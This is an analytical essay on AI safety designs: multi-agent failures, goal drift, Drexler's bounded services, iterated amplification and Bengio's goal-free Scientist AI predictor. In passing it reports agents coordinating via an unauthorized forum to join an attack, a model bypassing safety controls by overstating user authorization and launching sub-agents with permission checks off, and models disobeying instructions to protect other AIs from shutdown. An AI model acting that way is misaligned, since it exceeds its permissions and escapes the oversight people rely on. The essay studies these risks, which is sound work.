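The categories describe behavior visible in a log, and the same behavior can often have more than one cause. An agent that disregards another agent's warning may lack the context to understand it, assume that the lead agent will deal with it, or want to avoid a delay. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for a single failure because causes can interact. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at teams whose agents keep information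 private from one another. Some lead agents delegate work without integrating the results in both these teams and ordinary ones, while distortions of a task's scope get worse when information is private.

The failures most expected from a part that is hiding something seem to be uncommon. When *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the 14 categories to its own agents' logs, repeated steps made up 15.7%, actions that contradicted the agent's stated reasoning 13.2%, and disobeyed task instructions 11.8%. Ignoring another agent's input made up 1.9%, and withholding information 0.8%. These figures cover one system, and they might miss an agent that hid information well.

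### When the intermediate aim outlasts its use

A single agent can also lose its main goal partway through a job. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway et al., 2025) defines goal drift as a tendency to depart from the original goal, either because the surroundings offer a competing one or because the agent has been pursuing another goal as a means. For example, an agent told to reduce a company's emissions, but to raise money for this first, has drifted if it keeps making money after it has raised enough.

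All the agents the researchers tested drifted more in long tasks that required adaptation and in tasks that pressured them to abandon their goal, though some kept to their goals much better than others. When the researchers looked for the cause, they found evidence that agents become more likely to continue existing patterns as the text they are processing gets longer. For example, an agent that has made a hundred profitable investments may make another because that continues the pattern.

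The agent had been given the main goal and was working alone, so its failure resembles a mistaken handover between two phases of the same job. It could also be a small case of the third explanation, if the agent had started to want profit for its own sake. Making the usual investments unprofitable would be one way to test this. An agent that only repeats a pattern would keep buying them, while one that pursues profit would switch to whatever now earned money. The evidence about patterns favors repetition, which is less worrying because an agent repeating a habit doesn't look for ways around obstacles.

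*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a follow-up built on the original code, also concludes that pressure from an agent's context can undermine its goal. If long contexts are part of the problem, short-lived workers that start with a fresh context may be less prone to drift than the lead, which has to follow the whole job.

### How much evidence is there for the third explanation?

There is some evidence that agents knowingly act outside their assignments, but little evidence that agents assigned part of a task do so to protect a subgoal from the rest of their team.

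The most dramatic case is an attack on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. According to Infobae's summary of findings by the research organizations METR and Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated through an unauthorized forum. When agents on the forum found a way to carry out the attack, more than 90% of the 533 active agents joined in. They knew that this was unethical and outside their assignments, but believed that helping with the forum's research would be useful. Neither missing information nor a mistaken handover explains this well. But the agents seem to have adopted the forum's project, so this isn't a clear case of workers defending the subgoals they started with.

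Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 reports a few incidents in which the model got around safety controls, sometimes by overstating what its user had authorized. In very rare cases, it started sub-agents with their permission checks turned off. A lead agent might do this because it puts its task ahead of its limits or because it misunderstood its permissions. The incidents occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored, but at a rate just below that, a job that took 100,000 responses could still include several.

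The consulting agents that dropped their critics from later conversations may be a milder example. Leaving out an objector helps finish a projection on time. But an agent might also do it if it thought ethics was outside its job, and appointing an independent ethics lead raised the ethics score of Opus 4.1 teams above the single agent's.

Conflict is much easier to find when the system gives its parts different interests. For example, the agents that bid for steps of a larger task learned to shade their bids. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026), each agent served a different user, and the users shared something such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse than a single agent serving everyone, and some agents overrode other users' requests. But those agents represented users whose interests already conflicted before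 they delegated anything.

To test the third explanation directly, researchers could cancel a subtask halfway through, or make it harmful to the rest of the job, and tell the worker. A worker that had only lacked information would stop, while one that pursued its subgoal at the expense of the whole job might hide the problem, exaggerate the downsides of stopping or quietly continue. Neither Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments nor Kim and colleagues' budget-matched comparisons included such a test, so their results are better evidence that ordinary failures are common than that the third kind is absent.

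Even a clear result would apply only partly to the parts of a single network. A worker in a team is a complete model that has already learned to follow instructions. It receives its subgoal in words and usually stops when the job is done. If a part of a network pursued an aim, it would have acquired that aim in training and could keep it for as long as the network exists. Obedient workers are therefore weak evidence that training doesn't produce parts with aims of their own.

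Handovers may also work differently inside a network. Developers trained these models mostly to work alone and then put them in teams, so it isn't surprising that none of them looked after the whole task. Training adjusts all the parts of a network together to improve a shared score, so it should correct a bad handover that lowers the score, but not one whose harm the score doesn't measure. To check this, researchers first have to find the subgoals in the network's activity, as Bush and colleagues did for the Sokoban player, and then work out which parts use them. With a team, they can read the messages between agents.

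## Can bounded services add up to a generally capable system?

Reading the messages between agents helps people supervise a team, but the team still consists of agents. Another approach is to build a system from parts that each do one limited job and then stop. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, describes the most detailed version, Comprehensive AI Services, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Together, its many services would do everything that a single general agent could.

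Rohin Shah, in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service as an AI system that produces a limited result for a particular task, using limited time and resources. The limits don't apply to knowledge or skill. For example, a superhuman translation service might know a great deal about history, chemistry and psychology, but would use that knowledge only to translate.

There will always be tasks for which nobody has built a service, but Drexler argues that services can build new ones, because building a service is itself a task. One service can work out what a client wants, and others can propose designs, train a new system, test it and monitor it in use. If AI can eventually do every task that people do in AI research, the collection can extend itself, even though no program in it rewrites itself. Agents are then one kind of product that the services can make, not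 "a natural or necessary engine of progress".

### From a request to a staircase

Drexler describes how services could divide up engineering design, and the same division works for stairs. One service talks to the client and turns wishes and sketches into an informal description. A second translates that into technical requirements, such as the height of each step and the load it must bear. A third generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them. A shared library stores designs that might be useful again, and other services screen the best candidates before anyone builds one. A development service uses experience with finished stairs to release improved versions of the other services.

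None of these services has the job of getting stairs built. Drexler argues that a general agent would have to perform the same steps, so putting them all inside one program hides the complexity without removing it.

The system also needs a way to choose a service for each request. Drexler suggests representing tasks and services as vectors (lists of numbers) and looking for the service whose vector points most nearly in the same direction as the task's. A common measure of this is the cosine similarity,

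cos(q, k) = (q · k) / (|q| |k|),

where q represents the request and k the service. Suppose the three numbers in each vector stand for stairs, outdoor work and wiring, and a client wants garden steps, represented by (0.8, 0.6, 0). The similarity is 0.8 for an indoor-stairs service at (1, 0, 0), 0.6 for a garden-path service at (0, 1, 0), and 0 for a wiring service at (0, 0, 1). If the system requires at least 0.9, none of them will do, and it passes the request to a slower service that trains new ones. If that fails too, a research service can look for a new training method.

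Real systems use vectors with up to thousands of numbers, and Drexler cites a search method that finds the 100 nearest vectors among more than ten million in milliseconds. But a good match shows only that a service suits the task, not that the results of several services will fit together.

### Why a limited task might limit behavior

Training a system hard for a limited task should make it concentrate on that task. Shah compares a racing car, which designers optimize for speed, with a bus, which they optimize for carrying passengers. Suppose a stair-design service loses a tenth of a point for every minute it takes. If it spends 20 minutes working out how to win the next contract, it loses two points and its stairs are no better, so training will tend to eliminate such behavior.

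This argument covers the service but not everything it produces. In the comments on Shah's summary, Wei Dai imagined asking a planning service for a way to cure cancer. The service might run for only a limited time and still return a plan that causes human extinction. Shah agreed that the incentives to deceive people or gather resources could reappear in the plan, and thought they would be easier to deal with there, though he couldn't say exactly why. One advantage is that a person can read a plan and reject it, but not if someone in a hurry has connected the planner directly to the machines that carry out its plans.

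Drexler does not claim that services are automatically safe. In one of his examples, developers train a system with internet access to maximize the flow of money into certain accounts. The system could bet that a company's shares will fall, then manipulate the news or crash a power grid to make them fall. The task sounds narrow, but it puts few limits on how the system gets the money.

### Strong services and weak ones

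The most systematic criticism is Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). Ngo broadly agrees that AI services will be able to replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single system that can do nearly everything better than people. He disagrees about what comes next, arguing that powerful services are hard to make safe individually and that weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

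A service that only calculates step heights is easy to check, but a house-building system would need thousands like it and something to coordinate them. One service could instead handle the whole job of getting the stairs built. That would be easy to use, but the service would be an agent, because it would need a telephone, a budget and the ability to handle surprises.

Drexler returned to this problem in a later essay on "open agencies", organizations of AI models with separate roles. He points out that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". The same very capable model could propose plans, criticize them and carry them out, with separate instructions, a time limit and a budget for each role. The plans would pass between roles in a form people can read, and changing the goal would only require changing the instructions.

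This is a good answer to the problem of combining weak services, because the parts no longer have to be weak. It does less to show that strong parts are safe. If a capable model has learned an unwanted aim in training, giving it a narrow role limits what it can do but doesn't remove the aim, and copies of it in other roles may share it. Drexler recommends using models that differ from one another, and critics that compete to find faults and have no memory of earlier rounds. These measures make it harder for models to cooperate in deceiving people, but they don't help with a fault that all the critics miss.

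The thousand-agent proof of Fermat's theorem avoided much of the problem because Lean could check every result, but few tasks outside mathematics and programming have such a checker.

### Tasks that need one view of the whole

Ngo argues that many tasks don't separate into parts. While writing an essay criticizing Drexler's ideas, for example, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of them in mind and often revised it. It is hard to see how one service could hold that impression while another wrote the essay.

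This doesn't rule out services, since writing an essay is a limited task and one service could do all of it. But that service would need broad understanding. The harder a task is to divide, the larger and more capable the service must be. Dividing such a task anyway can make the result much worse, as it did for Kim and colleagues' Minecraft teams.

Ngo's next objection is that an advanced system may well contain modules, but would probably work better if training determined what they do and how they communicate, because people don't understand the best ways to represent knowledge well enough to specify them. If any useful piece of computation counted as a service, each lobe of the brain would be one, and dividing a mind into services would not make it any safer.

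Shah shared this doubt. He noted that systems trained end to end (as a whole, on the final result) had already overtaken more structured designs in computer vision and language. He expected services to come first, but thought a single general agent would outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one.

Drexler replies that nobody has explained how to train one system end to end on everything from conversation to driving, because the tasks have different inputs and measures of success. He also argues that specialized parts can learn things that training on a single task would miss. For example, children rarely chase balls onto roads but often chase them in playgrounds, so a driving system would do better with a part that had learned about people in many settings.

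Language models have since weakened this reply. Developers train a single network to predict widely varied text, so it can learn about children, balls and roads together. The network gets the benefit that Drexler expected from sharing specialized parts, without a separate part for each subject.

Drexler also cites a translation network with thousands of small "experts" and a component that sends each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. The experts specialized during training. This supports his view that dividing labor is efficient, but it also supports Ngo, because the network's designers did not choose the specialties and some were peculiar.

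Readable connections between whole models, however, have lasted better than Ngo's argument suggests. The teams of models that developers had built for research and programming by 2026 passed instructions and results in ordinary language or code. Such teams may eventually perform better with a learned language that people can't read. If so, developers will have to give up some performance to keep the messages readable.

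### Should one system do everything?

People use many of the same abilities for writing, planning and repairing a bicycle. Ngo argues that if many services need the same abilities, it will be more efficient to merge them into one system, especially if that system can pick up new tasks quickly without retraining. The merged system would be the kind of general system the services were supposed to replace.

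Drexler's report emphasizes a different way to share learning. A central developer can collect experience from many self-driving cars, train one improved program on it, and send that program to all of them. A thousand cars gather a thousand hours of driving in an hour, and each bears a thousandth of the cost of training. The program in each car doesn't need to learn while it drives.

The development of AI products partly supports both Ngo and Drexler. Ngo was right about shared abilities, because the same language model can translate, write software and answer medical questions, and it can often learn a new task from a few examples in its instructions. Drexler had expected specialized systems to provide these services, but he has since acknowledged that one general technology can provide many of them, and that general agents may be easier to build than he had thought.

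But developers do train these models centrally and then usually keep them fixed while people use them, as Drexler expected. They also often give a model a narrow role for a single job. Drexler's *Role architectures applying LLMs to consequential tasks* builds on this by proposing to use language models in many roles and give them tasks with a definite end, to keep them focused and predictable. In *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark credits Drexler with foreseeing that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of interacting services, rather than the single inscrutable agent that others had expected.

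Even so, many of the services people now use are agents. Drexler's model allows for this, since an agent can provide a service. The main question for safety is whether the agents' goals stay limited in scope and time.

### Who assigns the work?

Something has to decide which services to use and in what order. Ngo argues that this overseer would need a broad understanding of the world and would have to follow complex plans over long periods. That makes it much harder to keep limited than an image classifier. If it had a goal of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue that goal.

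Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer from limited services too. If so, they disagree about how well such an overseer could compete with a unified one. The Fermat project is a partial test. Its lead agent had to plan much further ahead than a helper proving a single lemma, but its job still had a definite end. So an overseer can need to plan far ahead without needing an unlimited goal.

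A business may not limit an AI system to a bounded service. Ngo imagines a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI system's advice or on the way another system carries it out. The company then has little reason to keep the executive. It may combine the two systems into one and tell it to maximize shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

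Drexler nevertheless expects people to keep control of the most important decisions. Fast reactions are an advantage in missile defense and financial trading, so people will hand decisions in those fields to machines. Strategy changes more slowly, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer excellent options for a person to choose from. If speed matters, the person can glance at the options and pick one.

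Human review works for a few large decisions. But if a company makes 1,000 smaller decisions a day and each takes five minutes to review, the reviews would take over 83 hours a day. The company would need more than ten full-time reviewers or would have to let the system decide most cases itself. Many small decisions can add up to a strategy that no person chose. Gwern's argument that agents outperform tools applies here, since a competitor without reviewers can act sooner.

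Bayesian Investor's *Agenty AGI how tempting* (2022) discusses a commenter's view that intelligence is the hard part and agency is separate from it. That view supports Drexler's claim that a system can be intelligent without being an agent, but it also suggests that people who have intelligent services could add agency fairly easily. Wei Dai similarly asks why somebody wouldn't assemble an agent from services as soon as possible. Drexler thinks people will probably build general agents unless something actively prevents it, and he sees no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents. He hopes the services will have improved security by then, but Wei Dai doubts there will be enough time between the arrival of such services and the arrival of agents.

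### Dividing an agent into parts

Several systems can each supply some of the four features of an agent (goals, situational awareness, planning capacity and implementation capacity). People already divide these features in several ways, and AI systems could fill the same roles.

| Arrangement | What the client supplies | What the helper supplies | Human example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning advisor | Goals, awareness of the situation, means to act | Planning | A coach who hears about a problem and suggests what to do |
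| Planning oracle | Goals, means to act | Awareness of the situation, planning | A doctor who runs tests and recommends treatment at home |
| Agentic tool | Goals, awareness of why the job matters | Planning, means to act, awareness of local details | A web designer who works from a brief |
| Autonomous agent | Goals only | Everything else | A doctor who follows the wishes of a patient in a coma |

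The division affects what can go wrong. A planning advisor depends on the client's description, so it can't notice that the oak is missing unless the client mentions it. A planning oracle can notice, but the client is less likely to spot a mistake in the oracle's picture of the situation. An agentic tool can also replace the oak, but it might use the boards meant for the kitchen floor. An autonomous agent needs the most trust, because the client may not be able to intervene.

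Each feature can also come from a separate part. The connections between the parts, called scaffolding, determine what information passes between them and when. Suppose a text file contains the goal "stairs finished by Friday". One program reads the delivery records and reports that there is no oak. A planner receives the goal and the report, and returns "order pine from the second yard". A third program sends the order, and a timer starts the cycle again an hour later.

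The file, the report, the plan and the order form don't pursue anything separately, but together they make a composite agent, a system that behaves as an agent even though its individual parts may not. If the second yard has no pine either, the next report will show that and the planner will suggest something else. The system keeps finding new ways to get the stairs finished, which Soares thinks long tasks require. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) argues more broadly that interactions among fairly simple AI agents, people and their surroundings can give the whole system a collective agency that its parts lack.

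A composite agent can therefore cause many of the same problems as any other agent. If the client decides on a bungalow and nobody changes the file, the system will keep ordering timber. But the client knows where the goal is stored and can change it, and the planner has no built-in preference for stairs that would make it resist the change. People can also read the reports and plans, stop the timer, or replace one part without retraining the rest.

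These advantages depend on keeping the parts separate. If developers train the whole loop to produce finished stairs, the planner may learn to write plans that the order program accepts too easily, or the reporting program may learn to leave out news that would stop the work. And if one part began to pursue its own aim, it could use the other parts, as in Benson-Tilsen's comparison with a wildfire.

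### Goals at more than one level

We still need a way to describe what a composite agent wants and how that relates to what its parts want. Majority voting shows why this is difficult. Suppose three services vote on a material for the stairs. One ranks the options by cost, one by strength and one by appearance, as follows.

| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
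| Cost | Pine | Steel | Oak |
| Strength | Steel | Oak | Pine |
| Appearance | Oak | Pine | Steel |

By two votes to one, the services prefer pine to steel, steel to oak, and oak to pine. Each service has consistent preferences, but the group's preferences go in a circle. No utility function U can represent them, because it would have to satisfy

U(pine) > U(steel) > U(oak) > U(pine).

Because a group of rational agents need not maximize any utility function, Drexler concludes that we shouldn't assume a system of services will act like one enormous agent. He is right, but such a system could still do harm. The three services could disagree about the wood and still agree that the stairs must be finished, however much that harms the neighbors.

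In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit uses a conversation with the AI model Claude to argue that researchers lack a good mathematical theory of agents made of other agents. He wants the theory to describe the parts and the whole as the same type of object. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract doesn't qualify, because a contract isn't an agent and so can't become part of a larger agent. The theory should also represent goals and beliefs, and cover real situations such as conflicts between an agent and its parts.

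A company, for example, might have an instrumental goal of making its employees more loyal. This could make the company more effective but leave the employees less able to pursue their own aims. Kulveit would like a theory that distinguishes this from a relationship in which the whole treats its parts kindly, and that defines what would count as a fair way for their values to change.

Existing theories meet some of these requirements. Kulveit thinks Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a mathematical description of agents and their surroundings, are better at representing actions than goals. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, describes everything roughly as beliefs and allows influence to run up and down between levels. Methods such as exit values and shadow prices show how to align parts that optimize whatever score they receive, but they don't describe a part that has its own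 view of the whole and tries to change the whole.

One commenter suggested that the key question might simply be whether the agent at the top is aligned. Kulveit replied that the whole may be a weaker agent than its parts. For example, a university's Tea Appreciation Society has some agency as a group, but much less than any of its members. The same commenter thought that treating a single human mind as several agents isn't very useful, and expected the same for the first general AI systems. This is a fair doubt about systems whose parts only report, plan or send orders. The theory is more clearly relevant to teams of language models, whose members can all act as agents. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?* estimates that only the equivalent of five to ten full-time researchers work in this wider area, which includes work by Ngo and Kulveit.

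### Many small questions

While services divide work by type of task, factored cognition breaks a hard question into many small ones that different workers can answer without knowing much about the rest. To decide which staircase to build, one worker might ask which designs fit the house, which are safe and which the client would like. Another might split the safety question into questions about the height of the steps, the handrail and the load. Workers keep splitting questions until each one is simple enough to answer directly.

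The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed iterated amplification as a way to train a model with this method. It starts with a model M₀ that can answer only easy questions. A person takes a harder question, splits it up, gives the pieces to copies of M₀ and combines their answers. Developers then train a new model, M₁, to imitate the person and the copies together. In general,

Mₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(H, Mₙ)),

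where H is the person, Amplify means letting the person use copies of the current model, and Distill means training one model to give the same answers directly. Each round adds a level to the tree of questions. If the person asks three questions each time and the training works perfectly, then after ten rounds the model does the work of a tree with 88,573 questions, though the person never had to ask more than three at once.

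Ngo thinks the objection about holistic tasks probably applies to iterated amplification too, but less strongly. Although people have to understand the smallest questions, there can be many layers above them that nobody fully understands. This makes the method more flexible than a set of services with readable connections, but it loses some of the transparency that makes services attractive.

Mistakes can also accumulate in a large tree, much as they do in a long job. A tree with three levels below the original question has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 questions. If workers answer each correctly 99% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result, the final answer is right with probability

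0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67.

Checks that catch and correct nine mistakes in ten raise this to about 0.96. With ten levels, even these checks would almost certainly let at least one mistake through. A large tree therefore needs much better checks, or a method of combining answers that works despite some errors. The Fermat team's equally deep tree held up only because Lean checked every step.

Dividing a question so finely also makes it hard to say who is responsible for the answer. A worker who sees only a question about timber prices can't tell whether the tree as a whole is being used to plan a house or a fraud. Shah compares services with iterated amplification. In an exchange with him, Wei Dai worries that the services most important for safety may appear only fairly high in the tree, or outside it. People could then use the simpler services lower down before anyone had built the safeguards.

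### How much capability is lost?

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five small algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. Neural networks learned to solve them without seeing correct answers to the full problems, and did so only modestly more slowly than networks that saw the answers. But each problem had a known way of splitting into exact subproblems. The experiments show that the training can work when a problem is divided well, but they did not test whether tasks like writing an essay or running a company can be divided that well.

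In a more recent experiment, *Decoupling Reasoning from Action* compared ways of organizing a GPT-4o agent on tasks that required planning and using software tools with 6 to 25 distractors present. One design kept planning and tool use in a single context window, while another assigned them to separate roles.

| Measure | Single context | Separate roles |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of which steps depend on others (score) | 5.95 | 5.67 |
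| Accuracy of the details given to tools (score) | 8.08 | 7.12 |
| Increase in response time under load | 3.24 times | 1.38 times |

Separating the roles lowered the first score by about 5% and the second by about 12%, but the system slowed down much less under load. One likely reason for the lower accuracy is that details get lost when one role passes a plan to another. GPT-4o is an old model, so the size of the loss may differ with current ones.

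Other experiments suggest that the loss depends mostly on the task. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, teams of agents easily beat a single agent at financial analysis but did much worse in Minecraft. The sepsis teams also had a loss that scoring each module separately would not have revealed.

All these comparisons measure the effect of dividing the work, and most of the divided systems still consisted of agents. To measure how much capability a system loses by using non-agentic parts, researchers would have to compare a persistent agent with a system composed of such parts, giving both the same model, information and budget. Naouali and colleagues' robot experiment comes close to providing the second system, since each request to the model was a limited task and a simple loop supplied the persistence. But it did not include an agent that kept its own memory and goals throughout the job,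 so it can't show whether such an agent would have completed more.

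## Can a predictor or a planner be powerful without having goals?

Drexler's services divide the work among many limited parts. It might also be possible to build one very capable part that only answers questions. A planner of this kind would return good plans, and a predictor would estimate how likely something is to be true or to happen. Neither would act, and ideally neither would prefer one outcome to another.

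### A search that cares about nothing

MIRI's idea of searching over stairs without making something that cares about stairs is easy to carry out when the candidates are drawings. A program can generate designs, score each one (by cost alone, for example), and print the best.

| Design | Cost | Effect on the wall shared with the neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| Free-standing oak stairs | $5,200 | None |
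| Pine stairs fixed to an inner wall | $4,100 | None |
| Steel steps anchored in the shared wall | $3,300 | Cracks it |

A weak search that finds only the first two designs returns the pine stairs. A stronger search also finds the steel steps and returns those, which saves $800 but cracks the neighbors' wall. The better search produces a worse result because a design may be very cheap only by shifting costs onto something the score doesn't measure.

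Nothing in the program favors steel. If someone adds the cost of repairing the wall to the score, say $9,000, the next run returns the pine stairs. A planner that wanted the steel stairs built would have a reason to keep them in first place, for example by underestimating the load on the wall. The two can look the same in a single drawing but differ over many questions. Nothing in a plain search favors getting the load wrong, and its mistakes change whenever the score changes. A planner with an aim would keep making mistakes that favored the same outcome, whether it was asked about cost, load or building rules.

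A better scoring rule, or an engineer who reads the plan, can prevent harm from a badly chosen plan, but neither is reliable against a capable planner that shapes its answers to get past them.

A hand-written search can't predict most side effects, because it only accounts for things its programmers specify, such as walls. A planner that could predict them would need broad knowledge of the world, which developers currently get by training large networks. Training might also produce goals that nobody chose, so the hard part is to train a system that has broad knowledge but no goals.

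### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues propose a predictor called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, affordances (ways to affect the world) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). Scientist AI would be highly intelligent, but it would have no goals and could only report probabilities.

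It has two components. The first, the world model, proposes theories about what causes what. It weights each theory T by how well it explains the data D and by how short it is:

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) · 2^(−L(T)),

where L(T) is the number of bits it takes to state the theory. The second component, the inference machine, answers questions by averaging over the theories. For a question X, the probability of an answer Y is

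P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) · P(T | D), summed over all theories T.

Suppose an oak board has failed a load test. One theory is that the boards are sound and one in ten fails. Another is that the batch is rotten and eight in ten fail, which takes three more bits to state. The first theory starts with 2³ = 8 times the weight, but the failure was 8 times as likely under the second, so the two are now equally probable. The inference machine calculates the chance that the next board will fail as (0.1 + 0.8)/2, or 45%. If that board fails too, the rotten-batch theory's weight rises to 8/9 and the estimate for the following board rises to 72%. A network trained by ordinary methods can settle on only one of several equally good explanations. After the first failure, it could confidently estimate a 10% chance of failure for boards that may well be rotten.

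No computer can list every theory, so a neural network would learn to approximate the average. It could train on examples generated by the world model, much as AlphaGo trained on games generated from the rules of Go. Those rules fit on a page, but playing well takes a large network. If the same is true of the world, the system could learn how things work from relatively little data and then keep improving its answers with more computation.

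Several features are meant to keep goals out.

| Feature | What it should prevent |
|---|---|
| Each question has exactly one correct probability | Choosing among equally correct answers for the sake of their effects |
| Training uses fixed data and ignores what answers cause | Learning to steer the world |
| The system keeps no memory between questions | Pursuing a plan across many answers |
| Questions can assume that the answer will have no influence | Predictions that make themselves true |
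| Shorter theories get more weight | Theories that carry a hidden agenda |

The first feature fails if a question assumes something impossible. The probability of Y given X is the probability of both divided by the probability of X. If X is impossible, this is 0/0, so every answer is equally correct. The design therefore rejects questions with impossible or extremely unlikely premises.

The last feature gives weaker protection. An agenda that takes ten bits to describe makes a theory 1,024 times less probable, but with a lot of data, the theory can make up for that by predicting each observation slightly better. Bengio and colleagues expect an agenda to make predictions worse, because it would use computation that could have improved accuracy. They add that researchers need to understand this threat better.

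### LawZero's safety case

LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. Its most detailed publication so far, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), is theoretical. It describes a Predictor that estimates probabilities and an Explainer that generates relevant hypotheses for the Predictor to evaluate. Ordinary computer code, called the scaffold, withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

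The central requirement is consequence-invariant training, which means that developers may not use the effects of the Predictor's answers to choose between versions of it. They may still train it to forecast those effects. But they can't pick the version whose forecasts proved most accurate in use, because a forecaster can also improve its record by making the world more predictable.

The paper then proves a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set level even with the scaffold's checks. In simplified notation,

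P(dangerous) ≤ C · R.

Suppose researchers group all possible Predictors by their training score. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

The proof doesn't supply these numbers. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many false answers that all fit together. If a plan needed 40 false answers and each had an independent 10% chance of occurring, the chance of all 40 occurring would be 10^−40. Bengio similarly argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that predictors with their own aims make up an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors.

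But false answers may not be independent. A single mesa-optimizer inside the network could produce all 40, and if training favors compact programs, it might multiply the share of such networks by far more than 1,000. Bengio and colleagues reply that the training signal never rewards harm, so training could favor dangerous Predictors only by accident. That is a good reason to expect C to be smaller than in training that rewards outcomes, but it doesn't show how small C would be.

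The safety case also doesn't cover several ways to cause harm, including misuse and honest mistakes. The Predictor estimates danger from the data, so if the data contain nothing about shared walls, an honest Predictor could approve the steel steps.

There is little experimental evidence yet. The 2026 paper lists requirements for turning raw text into suitable training data but gives no finished method. An experiment on LawZero's research page found that existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen models can often detect that researchers have disturbed their internal activity, but none of these models is a Scientist AI. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a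 guardrail that blocks harmful actions by other AI systems. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a trained Scientist AI is as capable as an ordinary language model, or less prone to develop aims.

### The intelligence forklift

Scientist AI would learn by explaining a fixed collection of data. According to one reply to Gwern's essay on tool and agent AIs, language models already get most of their intelligence from fixed data. The reply's term for a pretrained model is an "intelligence forklift". In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next piece of existing text, and this accounts for about 99.9% of the computation that went into a model like GPT-3.5. A light adapter then turns the predictor into a chatbot. On this view, agents are useful and people will build them, but predicting fixed data is hard to beat as a way to turn computation into intelligence.

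GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and developers have since made much more use of reinforcement learning. According to Bengio in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, pretraining provides encyclopedic knowledge, and reinforcement learning then teaches a model to reason at length before it answers, to carry out tasks with tools, and to behave in ways that human raters approve of.

The second stage, reinforcement learning, can make a large difference. In 2025, the company DeepSeek used it to train a pretrained model, mainly by rewarding correct answers. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, so more than three quarters of the final score came after pretraining. But reinforcement learning without pretraining would almost certainly have achieved nothing, because random text practically never solves a competition problem. Since each stage's contribution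 depends on the other, no single percentage can describe how much of the ability comes from prediction.

The DeepSeek result also doesn't show that the extra ability required acting in the world, because the model wrote out its reasoning and received a reward when the answer was right. A program might learn to search better over staircases in much the same way. Training with tools is different because it rewards a model for the results of its actions. The forklift argument is therefore stronger for questions a model can answer by thinking than for long jobs where it has to deal with surprises.

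Even if reinforcement learning added little to a model's abilities, it could still determine what the model uses them for.

Pretraining may also give a model goals. Bengio points out that people with goals wrote the text that models learn to imitate. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he gave the example of models that disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AIs from being shut down. He suspects that they learned this from human writing, because protecting other AIs doesn't obviously help a model earn rewards. This guess is plausible, and it explains why LawZero doesn't simply use a pretrained language model as its Predictor.

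### Does predicting agents create one?

A predictor that models people must represent their goals, plans and lies. One objection is that it may then start to behave like the people it models.

Suppose someone asks what a staircase will cost. A system trained to imitate contractors may answer $6,000 because a contractor would pad the estimate, even if the work costs only $4,500. Scientist AI is supposed to separate the estimate from the true cost by changing how it records its data. It marks nearly everything people write as a claim that somebody made, and uses a separate form for measurements, proofs and program outputs. "The contractor quoted $6,000" is then a fact to explain, and possible explanations include the true cost and the contractor's wish for a larger profit.

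Most subjects have few verified facts, so the system might learn the factual form well in mathematics and poorly elsewhere. To avoid this, training makes the system estimate whether each claim in the data is true. If many people write that the Earth is flat, for example, the system should find it more likely that they share a false belief than that the Earth is flat. Bengio and colleagues assume that the system will also distinguish what people claim from what is true in new subjects, but they say researchers still need to test this.

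A system can represent a goal without pursuing it. Kobayashi and colleagues' network, for example, tracked the destinations of the agents it predicted. But their experiment also showed that another part can turn such a representation into behavior. Similarly, a dishonest contractor could use a predictor that can detect padded bills to learn how to pad one.

A harder worry is that the network could contain information its answers don't reveal. Getting it to report this information is called eliciting latent knowledge. The Explainer helps by stating its reasons in ordinary language, and the Predictor checks whether the probabilities of those statements are consistent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some of the network's knowledge might be impossible to put into words. They argue that a hidden optimizer would have to either show up in the explanations or give many false answers that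 are consistent with each other, which they consider very unlikely in their safety case.

### Predictions that change the outcome

An honest prediction can affect the world because people act on it. Suppose builders stock up on oak whenever the system puts the chance of a shortage at 50% or more, and their stocking up raises that chance from 10% to 90%. The system would then be correct whether it announced 10% or 90%. A predictor with a stake in the oak market could announce whichever number suited it without ever saying anything false.

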